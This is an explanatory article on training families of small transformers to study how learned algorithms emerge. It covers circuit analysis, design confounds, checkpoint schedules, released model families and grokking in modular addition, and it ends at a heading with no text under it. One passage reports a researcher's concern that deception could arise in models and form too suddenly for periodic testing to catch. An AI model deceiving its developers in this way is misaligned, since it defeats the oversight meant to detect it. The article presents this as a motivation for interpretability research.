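# Training Families of Small Transformers to Study How Algorithms Emerge from Data

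## Background: small transformers, checkpoints and learned algorithms

A transformer is the kind of neural network used in almost every large language model today. Its behaviour comes from its weights, which are millions or billions of adjustable numbers. Training sets these numbers gradually so that the model gets better at predicting text. The trained model then carries out some procedure that no programmer wrote, and researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to recover such procedures from the weights.

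Some researchers study how an algorithm forms in weights that start out random, and what in the training data leads to that algorithm rather than a different one. They train a model family, a set of small transformers that differ only in one or more chosen factors, such as the number of layers or the training data. They save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at many points during training and work out what each copy computes.

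### How a model learns to predict text

Language models learn to predict the next token in a text. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of perhaps 50,000. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

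The loss measures how bad a prediction was. It equals −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. A probability of one half costs 0.69, a probability of one in a hundred costs 4.6, and blind guessing over 50,000 tokens costs about 10.8. Gradient descent lowers the average loss. For each weight w, the computer works out how the loss L would change if w rose slightly, and then moves w a little way in the direction that reduces L:

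w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here η is a small step size. Each step uses one batch of text and changes the model very little, and training takes many thousands of steps. A number called the seed determines the random choices in a run, such as the starting weights and the order of the data.

The loss depends only on a model's predictions, not on how the model computes them. A memorized table and a general rule that give the same probabilities have the same loss, so something else must determine which one a model learns.

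### The parts of a transformer

The model first looks up a vector, a list of numbers, for each token. This embedding is the initial value of the residual stream, a vector at each token's position that the layers update. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its result back in, so the final vector is the sum of the embedding and every layer's output. A last matrix, the unembedding, turns that vector into logits. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel, because it does no computing itself and the layers can communicate only through it. The length of the vector is the model's width, typically 768 in that paper's models, and the number of layers is the model's depth.

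Attention heads move information between positions, and each layer has several working in parallel. Each head multiplies the stream at every position by three learned matrices to produce three short vectors: a query and a key, which determine where the head gets information from, and a value, which determines what information it moves. The head scores each earlier position by taking the dot product of that position's key and the current position's query (it multiplies matching entries and adds the results). Softmax turns these attention scores into weights that add up to one. The head then averages the values using these weights, multiplies the average by a fourth matrix and adds the result to the stream at the current position.

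A multilayer perceptron, or MLP layer, works on one position at a time. It multiplies the stream vector by a matrix to get a longer vector, typically four times as long, applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return it to the original length. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes attention as mostly routing information and MLP layers as often transforming it or retrieving facts.

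### Reading an algorithm off the weights

Reverse-engineering a model means using its weights to work out a step-by-step description of what it does, specific enough to predict its behaviour. Elhage and colleagues compare this to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. The description is usually a circuit, a set of connected model parts that carry out an identifiable computation. Researchers test a proposed circuit by ablation, in which they remove a part, or replace its output with zeros or another stand-in, and measure what the model can no longer do.

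The simplest model in the 2021 study has no layers. It embeds a token and then unembeds it, so its prediction depends only on the current token. At best, it learns which tokens tend to follow each token, such as "Obama" after "Barack". The next model has one layer of attention heads and no MLP layer. Each component adds its output to the residual stream, so the logits are a sum of one term for the direct path from embedding to unembedding and one term for each head.

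Multiplying out a head's matrices gives two tables, each with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. The query-key table (the QK circuit) holds the attention score between each current token and each earlier token. The output-value table (the OV circuit) holds how much attending to an earlier token raises or lowers the logit of each possible next token. Together they encode skip-trigrams, patterns in which an earlier token, however far back, raises the chance of a certain continuation after the current one. For "keep … in mind", the QK table has a high entry for "in" attending to "keep", and the OV table has a high entry for "keep" raising "mind". Together, these entries make "mind" more likely after "in" whenever "keep" has appeared earlier.

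This reading also predicts a mistake. If the same head also handles "keep … at bay", then "at" attends to "keep", and "keep" raises "bay". But the OV table depends only on the token that the head attends to, not on the present token, so the head must also raise "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues found many such errors in their models' tables. These errors support the reading because the mechanism explains exactly why they occur, whereas they would look like noise to someone who saw only the model's outputs.

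Most of the capacity in a one-layer model went into simple copying. By the study's summary measure, 10 of the 12 heads were largely copying. Attending to a token raised the probability of the same token appearing again, in places where that token was a plausible next word.

These tables give only a limited understanding of the model. Each has about 2.5 billion entries, and Elhage and colleagues compare understanding one to understanding a huge database, where the method is clear but nobody can hold the contents in mind. They mention only in a footnote that softmax makes the earlier tokens compete for attention, so the effect of one depends on which others are present. Consider a toy language with only four strings: ACQT, ADQF, BCQF and BDQT. Let s(A) be the amount by which an earlier A pushes the prediction after Q towards T and away from F, and likewise for the other letters. The effects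 of skip-trigrams add up, so they would need s(A) + s(C) and s(B) + s(D) both positive, and s(A) + s(D) and s(B) + s(C) both negative. This is impossible, because both pairs add up to s(A) + s(B) + s(C) + s(D). Yet a one-layer model with two heads can predict all four strings. One head attends to B whenever B is present and then writes nothing; otherwise it attends to C or D, writing T for C and F for D. The other head attends to A whenever A is present and then writes nothing; otherwise it writes F for C and T for D.

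So skip-trigrams approximate what one-layer models compute. The approximation is apparently decent on ordinary text, but not excellent. A single table entry can mislead a reader who doesn't know which tokens tend to occur together in the data.

We can't answer the two opening questions from the tables of a finished model. The tables contain "keep … in mind", but they don't show when that entry developed, what the head was doing before, or how often the phrase had to occur in the training text for the head to learn it.

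### Why researchers use small models

Answering those questions takes many training runs, but large models are rarely trained more than once, and outsiders seldom get the intermediate checkpoints. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) object in *Position* that most circuit analysis covers a single model, often at a single checkpoint, so nobody knows whether the same circuit would form with a different seed. A research group can train hundreds of small models.

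Small models also allow exact control of the data. An experimenter can generate every training example, change one property and retrain. This is possible with larger models too, but the cost makes it rare. Barez and colleagues cite as a notable exception a project that trained three 6.9-billion-parameter models on differently filtered text. The weights are also easier to analyze in models with few layers. In a one-layer attention-only model, each head's output goes straight to the logits, which makes the tables above possible. With more layers, heads feed into other heads and the number of possible paths grows quickly.

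Simplifying a model and its training task makes an experiment less realistic. Elhage and colleagues left out MLP layers, which hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, and called their lack of progress on these layers a major weakness of the work. A model trained on one narrow task may also find a shortcut that a general model would not. For example, a single layer with two heads can perfectly complete sentences like "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a bag to" if the template never changes, but the circuit that researchers found for this task in a general language model is much more elaborate. Barez and colleagues give a similar warning about grokking, in which a model starts to perform well on unseen examples long after it has fitted its training examples. They point out that nobody has shown that the quantitative conclusions carry over to large-scale pretraining.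 Small models are good for finding out how an algorithm can form, but researchers have to check separately whether it forms that way in a large model.

### Where the research came from

The 2021 study, by a team at the AI company Anthropic, already compared transformers of different depths. Models with no layers learned pairs of tokens, and one-layer models learned skip-trigrams. Two-layer models learned a new mechanism, the induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. However, the team analysed the models only after training had finished.

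Neel Nanda, one of its authors, began publishing a long list of open problems at the end of 2022, in which he encouraged researchers to study training. He also released a dozen small language models of one to four layers for others to study. He argued that such toy models are useful because some of their circuits also appear in large models, and because taking them apart teaches researchers which tools and intuitions work, though he admitted that some techniques carry over poorly.

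Nanda's reasons for studying training had more to do with safety. He guessed that most circuits form suddenly, and that the loss curve looks smooth only because it averages over many small jumps. If so, measuring a partly formed circuit might reveal an ability before it shows in the model's behaviour. He wanted to know whether misaligned abilities such as deception, if they arise at all, would appear suddenly or gradually. A developer who tests a model periodically during training can catch a gradual change but may miss a sudden one. More ambitiously, he hoped researchers might learn to steer training away from such outcomes. He also saw the work as a test of the field's honesty, since people who say they can reverse-engineer networks should be able to explain some long-standing puzzles about how networks learn.

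Yet Nanda, whose priority was understanding finished models, doubted that this requires studying training. He argued that models are confusing enough without time as an extra dimension, and that shallow insights into training might help people build stronger models faster than they help anyone understand them. He allowed one exception, which was that studying training might be necessary if finished models are full of useless leftovers from its early stages.

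In the 2023 Gradient essay *Interpretability Creationism*, Naomi Saphra, who studies language model training, compared studying finished models to biology before Darwin. For centuries, Europeans thought a bird feeding a cuckoo chick was being hospitable, and only evolutionary history shows that the bird is being tricked. Similarly, a structure in a trained network can be vestigial or a side effect of something else, and a researcher who sees only the final model will be tempted to invent a purpose for it.

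Saphra's best example is neurons in image classifiers that respond strongly to a single class, such as cats. These neurons look essential, but networks perform better when researchers stop them from developing, as she explained in a 2025 Quanta Magazine interview, *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves*. Later work found that they form early in training and then persist. In her view, ablating a neuron at the end of training doesn't fully protect against mistaking it for essential, because the neuron can interact with so much else in the network that removing it does damage for reasons unrelated to its supposed job.

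Timing gives a further check. If a structure is responsible for an ability, the two should appear together, or the structure slightly earlier. Comparing seeds gives another, since a link between structure and behaviour that holds across many runs is unlikely to be an accident of one. Saphra insists that causal claims still need interventions, and that plenty of simple claims about a finished model need no history at all. She proposes only that researchers run the same analysis on several checkpoints and see whether the explanation still makes sense. That seems hard to object to where the checkpoints exist, and it takes little extra work. Nanda's doubt applies more strongly to the larger programme of explaining training as a whole.

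### Two names for the study of training

In 2025, Jesse Hoogland of the research organisation Timaeus distinguished two easily confused terms for this research. He uses "interpretability over time" for applying any interpretability method throughout training to see how structure forms, a practice that predates his group and isn't tied to a particular theory. "Developmental interpretability", a term he and his colleagues introduced in 2023, is narrower. It replaces gradient descent, which is easy to run but hard to describe mathematically, with an idealized Bayesian learner, which is easy to describe mathematically but hard to run. It then uses singular learning theory, a branch of statistics, to predict how that learner would move between stages, and applies the resulting predictions and measuring tools to real training runs. The best known of these tools is the local learning coefficient,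 an estimate of a model's effective complexity. Barez and colleagues instead distinguish the two approaches by purpose. In their view, developmental interpretability mainly aims to explain how models develop, while the broader approach aims to predict and change the outcome.

Most work on small model families is interpretability over time in Hoogland's sense. The narrower programme also assumes that the sudden changes seen in training correspond to phase transitions of the Bayesian learner. A training run follows one path through weight space, while a Bayesian learner spreads probability over the whole space. When the programme began, its founders presented the link between the two as a conjecture.

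## Choosing the models, the data and the checkpoints

To find out whether depth affects which algorithm forms, a researcher can train two models that differ only in depth and compare them. But a transformer's dimensions depend on one another, and changing one usually changes something else that could also explain the result. Much of the work of designing a model family is handling these confounds. The researcher also has to decide how many seeds to run, when to save checkpoints and what data to use, and most of these choices are hard to change without retraining everything.

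### Depth and the number of weights

In a standard transformer of width d, each layer has about 4d² weights in its attention matrices and 8d² in its MLP matrices, so L layers have about 12Ld² weights, not counting the embedding and unembedding. This formula fits real models closely. For example, the smallest model in *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023), a family of language models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, has 6 layers and a width of 512. The formula gives 18.87 million weights for this model, and the true count, also without the embedding and unembedding, is 18.92 million.

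Doubling the depth at a fixed width doubles the number of weights in the layers. If the deeper model learns an algorithm that the shallower one doesn't, the reason may be that heads in a later layer can use the output of earlier heads, or that the model has more weights. The researcher can keep the number of weights constant by making the deeper model narrower, but then the models differ in width as well as depth. For example, 4 layers of width 512 and 16 layers of width 256 both have about 12.6 million weights.

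It helps to add weights in some other way and see whether that has the same effect. Timaeus' *Models* (2024) includes collections of attention-only transformers built around one base model with 2 layers, 8 heads and a width of 256. One collection varies the number of layers from 0 to 6, another the number of heads from 1 to 64, and a third the width from 8 to 2,048. The two-layer model with 64 heads has about 7.0 million weights, while the six-layer model has about 4.4 million. If the six-layer model can do something that the 64-head model can't, the number of weights isn't the reason.

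Timaeus' model listing puts these two models in the opposite order, with 9.13 million parameters for the 64-head model and 10.7 million for the six-layer one. These figures almost certainly include masks, the tables of true-or-false entries that stop attention heads from looking ahead in the text. The final weights file for the base model, Timaeus' *L2* (2024), takes up 15.5 MB, which fits 3.35 million 32-bit weights plus 2.1 million one-byte mask entries, rather than the 5.45 million weights that the listed count suggests.

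Embeddings also inflate parameter counts, especially in small models. Only 18.9 million of the smallest Pythia model's 70 million parameters are in its layers, compared with 11.3 billion of the largest model's 12 billion. Biderman and colleagues therefore recommend excluding embeddings when measuring size.

### Width and the learning rate

Wider models usually need a lower learning rate, which is the step size η in the update rule. Most transformers train with Adam, a version of gradient descent that rescales each weight's gradient by its recent size, so every weight moves by roughly η at each step. Suppose one number inside the model is a weighted sum of N inputs, each about 1 in size. If a training step moves all N weights by η, each in the direction that raises the sum, the sum rises by about ηN. In a model twice as wide, it rises twice as much, so a rate that works for the narrow model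 may make the wide one unstable. To keep the change constant, η must fall in proportion to 1/N. Across the Pythia models, the learning rate falls by a factor of about 8 as the width grows by a factor of 10, although the depth changes too.

Diehl Martinez, Africa and colleagues (2025) took the other approach in *A Modular Framework for Hypothesis-Driven Small Language Model Research*. Their Pico models have widths of 96, 384, 768 and 1,536, all with 12 layers, 12 heads and a learning rate of 0.0003. A rate that suits a width of 768 is probably too low for a width of 96, so the narrowest model may do badly because it learns slowly rather than because it lacks capacity. Its perplexity (e raised to the power of the average loss) on a standard set of texts is 136, against 87 for a Pythia model of similar size. The next Pico model up roughly matches its Pythia counterpart, at 42 against 44. The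 low learning rate may partly explain the narrowest model's higher perplexity, but the two families differ in too many other ways to tell.

Tuning the learning rate separately at each width deals with the problem but multiplies the number of runs. Maximal update parameterization (µP) needs fewer runs because it scales the starting weights and step sizes with width, so that the best learning rate for a narrow model is close to the best for a wide one. If neither method is practical, a researcher can at least train the narrowest and widest models at two or three learning rates and check that the conclusion stays the same.

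### The number and size of heads

The number of attention heads times the size of each head's query, key and value vectors usually equals the model's width, so adding heads at a fixed width makes each one smaller. At a width of 256, the base model's 8 heads have size 32, the 32 heads in Timaeus' *H32-dh8* (2024) have size 8, and the 64 heads in Timaeus' *H64-dh4* (2024) have size 4. All three models have the same number of attention weights, but a head of size 4 computes its attention scores by comparing vectors of only four numbers, which limits how finely it can tell tokens apart. If a circuit doesn't form in the 64-head model, the heads may be too small for it.

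Timaeus separated the number of heads from their size by dropping the usual rule that ties the two together. One collection keeps the head size at 32 and varies the number of heads. Other models, such as Timaeus' *H8-dh128* (2024), keep 8 heads and vary their size. Both sweeps also change the number of weights, so neither isolates one factor on its own. But if an effect appears whenever the number of heads rises, whether or not the heads shrink and whether or not the model gains weights, the number of heads is probably the cause.

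The same rule complicates comparing Pico models of different widths. They all have 12 heads, so head size grows from 8 in the narrowest model to 128 in the widest.

### Holding everything else fixed

Models in a family can differ by accident. In the first version of Pythia, three of the eight sizes trained on batches of 4 million tokens and the rest on batches of 2 million. The learning rate also fell to zero by the end of training in the two largest models, but only to a tenth of its peak in the others. Biderman and colleagues didn't expect these differences to affect their findings much, but they retrained the whole family, repeated their analyses and confirmed that the findings held.

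To give every size the same design, they also accepted some choices that they expected to make the smaller models worse, such as running each layer's attention and MLP in parallel. This is sensible when the aim is to compare models rather than to build the best one at each size. To their surprise, the models performed about as well as others of the same size.

Models can also share their random starting weights and data order. Nanda's dozen small models have one to four layers. At each depth, one model has only attention and two add different kinds of MLP layer. These three started with the same weights in the parts they share and trained on the same data in the same order, so differences between them are less likely to be due to chance. Models of different widths can't share starting weights because their matrices have different shapes, but they can still train on the same data in the same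 order.

### How many seeds

A circuit that forms in only half of all runs will still form in three runs out of three one time in eight. By the usual 5% standard, three out of three rules out only formation rates below about 37%, while ten out of ten rules out rates below about 74%. Three seeds can therefore show that a result isn't a one-off, but not that it nearly always happens.

Detecting rare failures takes more runs. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) extended five sizes of Pythia to ten seeds each, and two of the ten runs at the largest size became unstable. Three seeds drawn at random from those ten would miss both unstable runs 47% of the time.

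A seed also usually changes more than one thing. In PolyPythias it sets both the starting weights and the data. A new seed produces new sequences, rather than the old ones in a new order, because the training software shuffles whole documents before joining them and cutting them into sequences. If two runs differ, a researcher can't tell from the runs alone whether the starting weights or the data caused the difference. To find out, they would have to set the two separately and train a model on each combination, so three sets of starting weights and three data orders would require nine runs.

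### A budget

Suppose a researcher wants to try four depths, four widths, three datasets and three seeds. Training every combination takes 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 = 144 runs. If each model had 5.45 million 32-bit parameters, one checkpoint would take up 5.45 million × 4 bytes, or about 22 MB. With 100 checkpoints per run, the total would be about 314 GB, which fits on an ordinary disk.

In real projects, the models aren't all the same size, and the wide ones take up most of the space. In the Timaeus width sweep, the model of width 16 has about 0.2 million weights, excluding masks, which is a sixteenth as many as the base model. Checkpoints also often hold more than weights. Each checkpoint of the smallest Pico model takes up 151 MB, more than three times what its 11 million parameters need. This is probably mainly because Diehl Martinez and colleagues also save the state of the optimizer, since Adam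 keeps two running averages for every weight and a run can't resume exactly without them. A checkpoint of the largest Pico model takes up 7.5 GB, so saving one every 1,000 steps over 125,000 steps takes about 940 GB, three times as much space as the whole imaginary grid.

Few groups train a full grid. Timaeus mostly changed one factor at a time from its base model. In the example above, that would mean training the base, three other depths, three other widths and two other datasets, which makes 9 designs and 27 runs instead of 144. But these runs can't show whether the factors interact, for instance whether depth matters only with one of the datasets. A full grid shows such interactions and also tests each depth in 36 runs. A reasonable compromise is to change one factor at a time first, then train a small grid over the two that matter most.

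Compute is often a bigger constraint than storage. Training the four Pico models took about 24,000 GPU-hours. Analysing checkpoints also takes a lot of compute, and van der Wal and colleagues ran their performance tests on only a fraction of those they had saved.

### When to save

A model changes fastest at the start of training, when the loss falls steeply and the first circuits form. Evenly spaced checkpoints would miss most of this, so researchers often use logarithmic spacing, in which each checkpoint comes a fixed percentage later than the last. Timaeus' *Dodecahedron-32M*, a 2026 language model with 32 million parameters, has 53 checkpoints from step 1 to step 9,536. After the first few, each comes about 17% later than the one before. The first 165 steps contain 27 of the checkpoints, whereas even spacing would put the first one at about step 180.

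Only five of the 53 checkpoints are in the second half of training, and the last two are almost 1,400 steps apart. A sudden late change, such as grokking, could begin and end between them.

Pythia combines both kinds of spacing. It has 154 checkpoints, saved at step 0, at powers of two from step 1 to step 512, and then every 1,000 steps up to 143,000. This covers the later stages well, but checkpoints are sparse where the two schedules meet, with saves at steps 512, 1,000 and 2,000. At about 2 million tokens per step, these are roughly 1.1, 2.1 and 4.2 billion tokens into training. Van der Wal and colleagues point out that an earlier study found induction heads forming at around 2.5 billion tokens, so one of the best-known changes in training happens where Pythia has few checkpoints.

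Comparing models at the same step can also mislead, because larger models often learn faster. A circuit that is missing from a small model at step 10,000 may form later. With enough checkpoints, a researcher can compare models at the same loss as well as at the same step.

### Recording the order of the data

All the Pythia models were trained on the same batches in the same order, so different training text can't explain a difference between a large model and a small one at the same checkpoint. Biderman and colleagues also released a tool that reconstructs the batch for any step. With it, a researcher can look up what a model was trained on just before a circuit appeared, or go back to a checkpoint, change the data that follows and resume training. Biderman and colleagues did the latter when they replaced masculine pronouns with feminine ones in the last 7% or 21% of training. A researcher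 could also rerun a short stretch of training on the original batches and save more often, which would fill the gap in the checkpoints around step 1,000.

The batch size also needs to be recorded. For its Dodecahedron models, Timaeus gives a batch size of about 524,000 tokens per step and a total of 40 billion training tokens, but 9,536 steps of that size make only 5 billion. The two figures agree if each of the eight GPUs processed 524,000 tokens at every step. In that case, anyone who used the stated batch size to compare these models with Pythia would place every event at one eighth of its true token count.

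### The released families compared

The names of Nanda's releases describe the models. For example, *Attn_Only_1L512W_C4_Code* (2022) is an attention-only model with one layer and a width of 512, trained on the C4 collection of web text and on code. Timaeus' *Dodecahedron-67M* is a larger version of the 32-million-parameter model, with the same data and checkpoint steps. The SimpleStories project provides five models trained on short synthetic stories.

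| Family | Sizes | What varies | Data | Seeds | Checkpoints per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nanda's small models | 1 to 4 layers | Depth; attention only or two kinds of MLP | C4 web text, 20% Python code | One per depth, shared by the three types | About 200, denser early |
| Timaeus' sweeps | 0 to 6 layers, widths 8 to 2,048 | Layers, heads, head size or width | Ordinary text | One, with apparent extra seeds for the base design | Saved throughout, up to step 75,000 |
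| Timaeus' Dodecahedron | 32M and 67M | Depth (16 or 20), width (384 or 512) and heads together | 40 billion tokens of FineWeb | One | 53, logarithmic |
| Pythia, Biderman and colleagues | Eight, 70M to 12B | Depth, width, heads and learning rate together; duplicates kept or removed | The Pile | One | 154 |
| PolyPythias, van der Wal and colleagues | Five, 14M to 410M | Seed and size | The Pile | Ten | 154 |
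| Pico, Diehl Martinez and colleagues | Four, 11M to 570M | Width and head size | Dolma | One | Every 1,000 steps |
| SimpleStories | Five, 1.25M to 35M | Depth, width and heads | Synthetic stories | One | None listed |

Pythia is a poor choice for studying depth alone, since its billion-parameter model has fewer layers (16) than its 410-million-parameter model (24). Nanda's models and the Timaeus layer sweep are better for that. SimpleStories has one suitable pair, a 10-layer and a 12-layer model with the same width and number of heads, but such a small difference in depth may have little effect.

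Only Pythia varies the data, training one set of models on the Pile and another on a version without near-duplicates. Both sets trained on repeated text, which complicates the comparison. The original Pile has 334 billion tokens, so 300 billion tokens of training covered less than one pass, but that pass included repeated documents. The version without near-duplicates has 207 billion tokens, so reaching 300 billion took about one and a half passes, and part of the collection was used twice. Researchers who want to know how data shapes an algorithm usually have to train their own models.

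### Three kinds of training data

In a synthetic task, the experimenter writes the rule that generates the data and can often calculate the best possible loss. If the token after A is B three quarters of the time and C otherwise, no model can average below −(0.75 ln 0.75 + 0.25 ln 0.25) ≈ 0.56 on that prediction. A model that reaches 0.56 has learned the odds, and the gap above 0.56 measures how far a model is from learning them. The experimenter can also test the model on inputs that never appeared in training. This control makes synthetic tasks the best way to show that a property of the data causes an algorithm to form. However, reaching the lowest possible loss doesn't identify the algorithm the model uses, and an algorithm that forms in a model trained on one task might not form in a model that has to fit thousands of other patterns with the same weights.

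Simplified language is closer to real text. TinyStories (Ronen Eldan and Yuanzhi Li, 2023) has about two million short stories in simple English, written by language models. Models of up to about 30 million parameters can learn to write coherent stories from it, so researchers can study grammar and plot in models small enough to analyze in detail. But according to SimpleStories, the stories follow a small set of formulas, and some contain stray characters or grammatical errors, or duplicate other stories. The project generated more varied stories with a newer model, labeled them and trained a tokenizer with a smaller vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. Duplicates matter in a study of memorization because a model may memorize a story only because it appeared several times. Formulaic stories are also a problem because a model that learns the stock plots may look as if it has learned something more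 general about stories.

In *TinySQL*, Harrasse, Quirke and colleagues (2025) chose database queries as another middle ground. Their dataset pairs requests in English with queries in SQL, the standard language for databases, and progresses from basic operations to advanced ones. They used it to train models with 33 million to a billion parameters. Because SQL has strict rules, a researcher can often tell which word in the request should determine a given part of the query, then look for the circuit that connects the two. This is seldom possible with stories, because many continuations are equally good. But a circuit that copies a column name into a query may have little to do with how models handle ordinary sentences.

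Nobody knows the lowest possible loss on ordinary web text, and it is hard to change one property of the text without changing others. If a researcher removes every passage that repeats a phrase, the remaining text will probably also contain fewer lists, legal documents and song lyrics. A change in the trained model could come from the loss of repetition or from any of these other differences. But web text is much closer to what large language models learn from, so findings from it are more likely to carry over to them.

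## Modular addition: following one algorithm through training

Researchers have followed addition modulo a prime p through training more closely than any other synthetic task. Adding modulo p means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by p. Modulo 7, for example, 3 + 5 gives 1. The task is small enough that an experimenter can list every question with its answer and hold some back for testing.

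In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues first worked out how a fully trained model computes its answers. They then used that understanding to design measurements, which they applied to the model's earlier checkpoints.

The main model has one layer, a width of 128, four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons. Its input is "a b =", where a and b are numbers from 0 to 112, and it predicts their sum modulo 113 at the equals sign. It trained on 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs for 40,000 epochs (passes through the training data). Each step used the whole training set, so an epoch was a single step. A rerun of the same set-up in *Generalization in Neural Networks Through the Lens of Magnitude Potential* (2026) took only 3.7 minutes on a single GPU.

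Accuracy on the training pairs soon reached 100%, while accuracy on the unseen pairs stayed low. The model started to get the unseen pairs right only after around 10,000 epochs, and then it quickly got nearly all of them right. This is grokking, which Power and colleagues first reported in 2022. The late improvement is puzzling because the training loss was already close to zero, so the model seemed to have little left to learn.

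### Numbers as angles

The model places each number on a circle. At frequency k, the number a becomes the point at angle 2πka/p, with coordinates cos(2πka/p) and sin(2πka/p). Adding two numbers then amounts to adding their angles. A full turn changes nothing, which takes care of the remainder. The score of each possible answer c is approximately

score(c) = Σₖ αₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

where the sum runs over a few frequencies and αₖ is the weight of each. A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when its angle is a whole number of turns, so every term is at its maximum when c is the right answer.

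With p = 7, k = 1, a = 3 and b = 5, the correct answer, c = 1, scores cos(2π · 7/7) = 1. The answer c = 2 scores cos(2π · 6/7) ≈ 0.62, as does c = 0, and the remaining answers score below zero. Adding a second frequency, k = 2, widens the gap. It adds 1 to the score for c = 1 and about −0.22 to the score for c = 2, so with equal weights the totals are 2 and 0.40.

With p = 113, a single frequency leaves almost no gap between the right answer, which scores 1, and the best wrong answers, which score 0.998. The main model used frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. At frequency 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores almost as high as the right one, but at frequency 35 it scores −0.99.

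To add angles, the network has to multiply, because

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y
sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

An attention head can compute products because its output is an attention weight times a value, and here both depend on the input numbers. In the main model, two of the four heads each computed products at one frequency, and the other two mainly amplified the embeddings. The MLP layer completed the sums, and the final matrices then compared the summed angle with the angle of each c.

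### Checking the algorithm

Nanda and colleagues found these frequencies with a Fourier transform, which rewrites a list of values as a sum of waves. A list of 113 values has 56 possible frequencies. The embedding had sizeable components at only six of them, and the rest of the model used five. The matrix from the MLP neurons to the logits consisted almost entirely of ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies. For 433 of the 512 neurons, waves and products of waves at a single frequency explained more than 85% of the variation.

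The model might not use a pattern found in its weights, so the team also ran ablations. Removing the ten directions raised the loss from 0.00000024 to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 expected from guessing uniformly among the 113 answers. Keeping only the ten directions and removing the rest of the MLP output halved the loss. So the model relied on these directions, and the rest of the MLP output made it slightly worse.

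Four other seeds gave the same algorithm with three or four key frequencies each, and the frequencies differed from seed to seed. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes this selection as a "lottery ticket" mechanism, in which some features dominate because their random starting weights happened to favor them. This doesn't explain why training finds waves at all. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) points out that gradient descent need not discover waves just because they can solve the task, and tries to derive them from statistics of the training data. According to *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026), the last layer usually becomes visibly organized into a circle before the embeddings do.

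### Restricted and excluded loss

Barez and colleagues define a progress measure as a number computed from a model's internals that changes continuously as a mechanism forms, so it can show progress before the model's behavior changes. Nanda and colleagues built two such measures from their ablations.

Restricted loss is the loss when only the key frequencies remain in the logits. To compute it, the researcher applies a Fourier transform to the logits over all pairs (a, b), keeps the constant term and the waves in a + b at the key frequencies, and sets everything else to zero. A low restricted loss means the trigonometric circuit could solve the task by itself.

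To measure excluded loss, the researcher does the reverse, removing the key frequencies, keeping the rest, and computing the loss on the training pairs. A memorized table would not be expected to favor any frequency, so it should still work after a few are removed. If excluded loss is low, the model can answer its training questions without the circuit.

Together the two measures divide the main run into three phases:

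| Phase | Epochs | Training loss | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0 to 1,400 | Falls | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Low, flat | High, flat | Starts to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Low | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

In the first phase, the model memorizes its training answers without using the key frequencies. During the next 8,000 epochs, training and test loss hardly change, but excluded loss rises, so the model increasingly relies on the circuit even for pairs it had already memorized. In the cleanup phase, it loses what remains of the memorized solution. All five seeds finished memorizing by about epoch 1,400, but the timing of the later phases varied.

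*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) reports the same three phases, partly overlapping, in a model trained on a different group operation. (A group is a set with an addition-like way of combining its elements.) Later researchers disputed that study's account of the algorithm, which is a reason not to treat a plausible pair of curves as proof that the proposed algorithm is right.

Both measures also have to wait until training ends, because the key frequencies come from the finished model. Nanda and colleagues suggest computing excluded loss for each of the 56 frequencies and taking the highest, which avoids choosing frequencies in advance. They had no way to predict when the jump would come.

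### Why the circuit replaces the memorized answers

Nanda and colleagues' explanation is weight decay, a common training technique that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. With their settings, it removes 0.1% per step, so a weight that nothing else changed would halve in about 700 steps. Once the training loss is near zero, the gradient is weak and the shrinking has more effect. Weight decay then favors the circuit because it can produce the right answers with smaller weights than a memorized table can.

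If this explanation is right, more training data should favor the circuit, because a memorized table needs more weight as the number of training pairs grows, while the circuit needs the same weight however many pairs there are. The results fit this prediction. Models trained on 60% or more of the pairs generalized at once, those trained on 30% to 50% grokked, and those trained on 10% or 20% failed to generalize within 40,000 epochs. With p = 53 there are far fewer pairs to memorize, and models generalized only when the team raised the weight decay from 1 to 5. Barez and colleagues add that Varma and colleagues used this idea of competing circuits in 2023 to predict two effects that nobody had yet seen, and then confirmed them. In one, "ungrokking", a model that has generalized goes back to memorizing when it continues training on too little data.

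Stronger evidence comes from changing the weights' size directly. Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay*, intervened at the moment when a model had finished memorizing. They either switched off weight decay or froze the overall size of the weights. None of the six altered runs grokked, while all three unaltered ones did. They also gave a formula for the delay:

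delay ≈ ln(V₁/V₂) / (2κηλ)

Here V₁ is the sum of the squared weights when memorization ends, V₂ is the level at which test accuracy jumps, η is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay. The constant κ, about 0.24 for one-layer models, accounts for the optimizer partly counteracting the shrinkage. The formula gives the time an exponentially shrinking quantity takes to reach a threshold. After Truong and colleagues fitted κ and V₂ on one setting, the formula predicted the delay in 26 runs with other settings to within 17.7% on average, across delays that varied by a factor of 41. They have no derivation of κ, so it has to be measured for each new architecture. Smaller weights alone were also not enough for test accuracy to jump. The weights had to change direction by about 47 degrees, and in the altered runs they turned by only about 12.

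### Why test accuracy jumps

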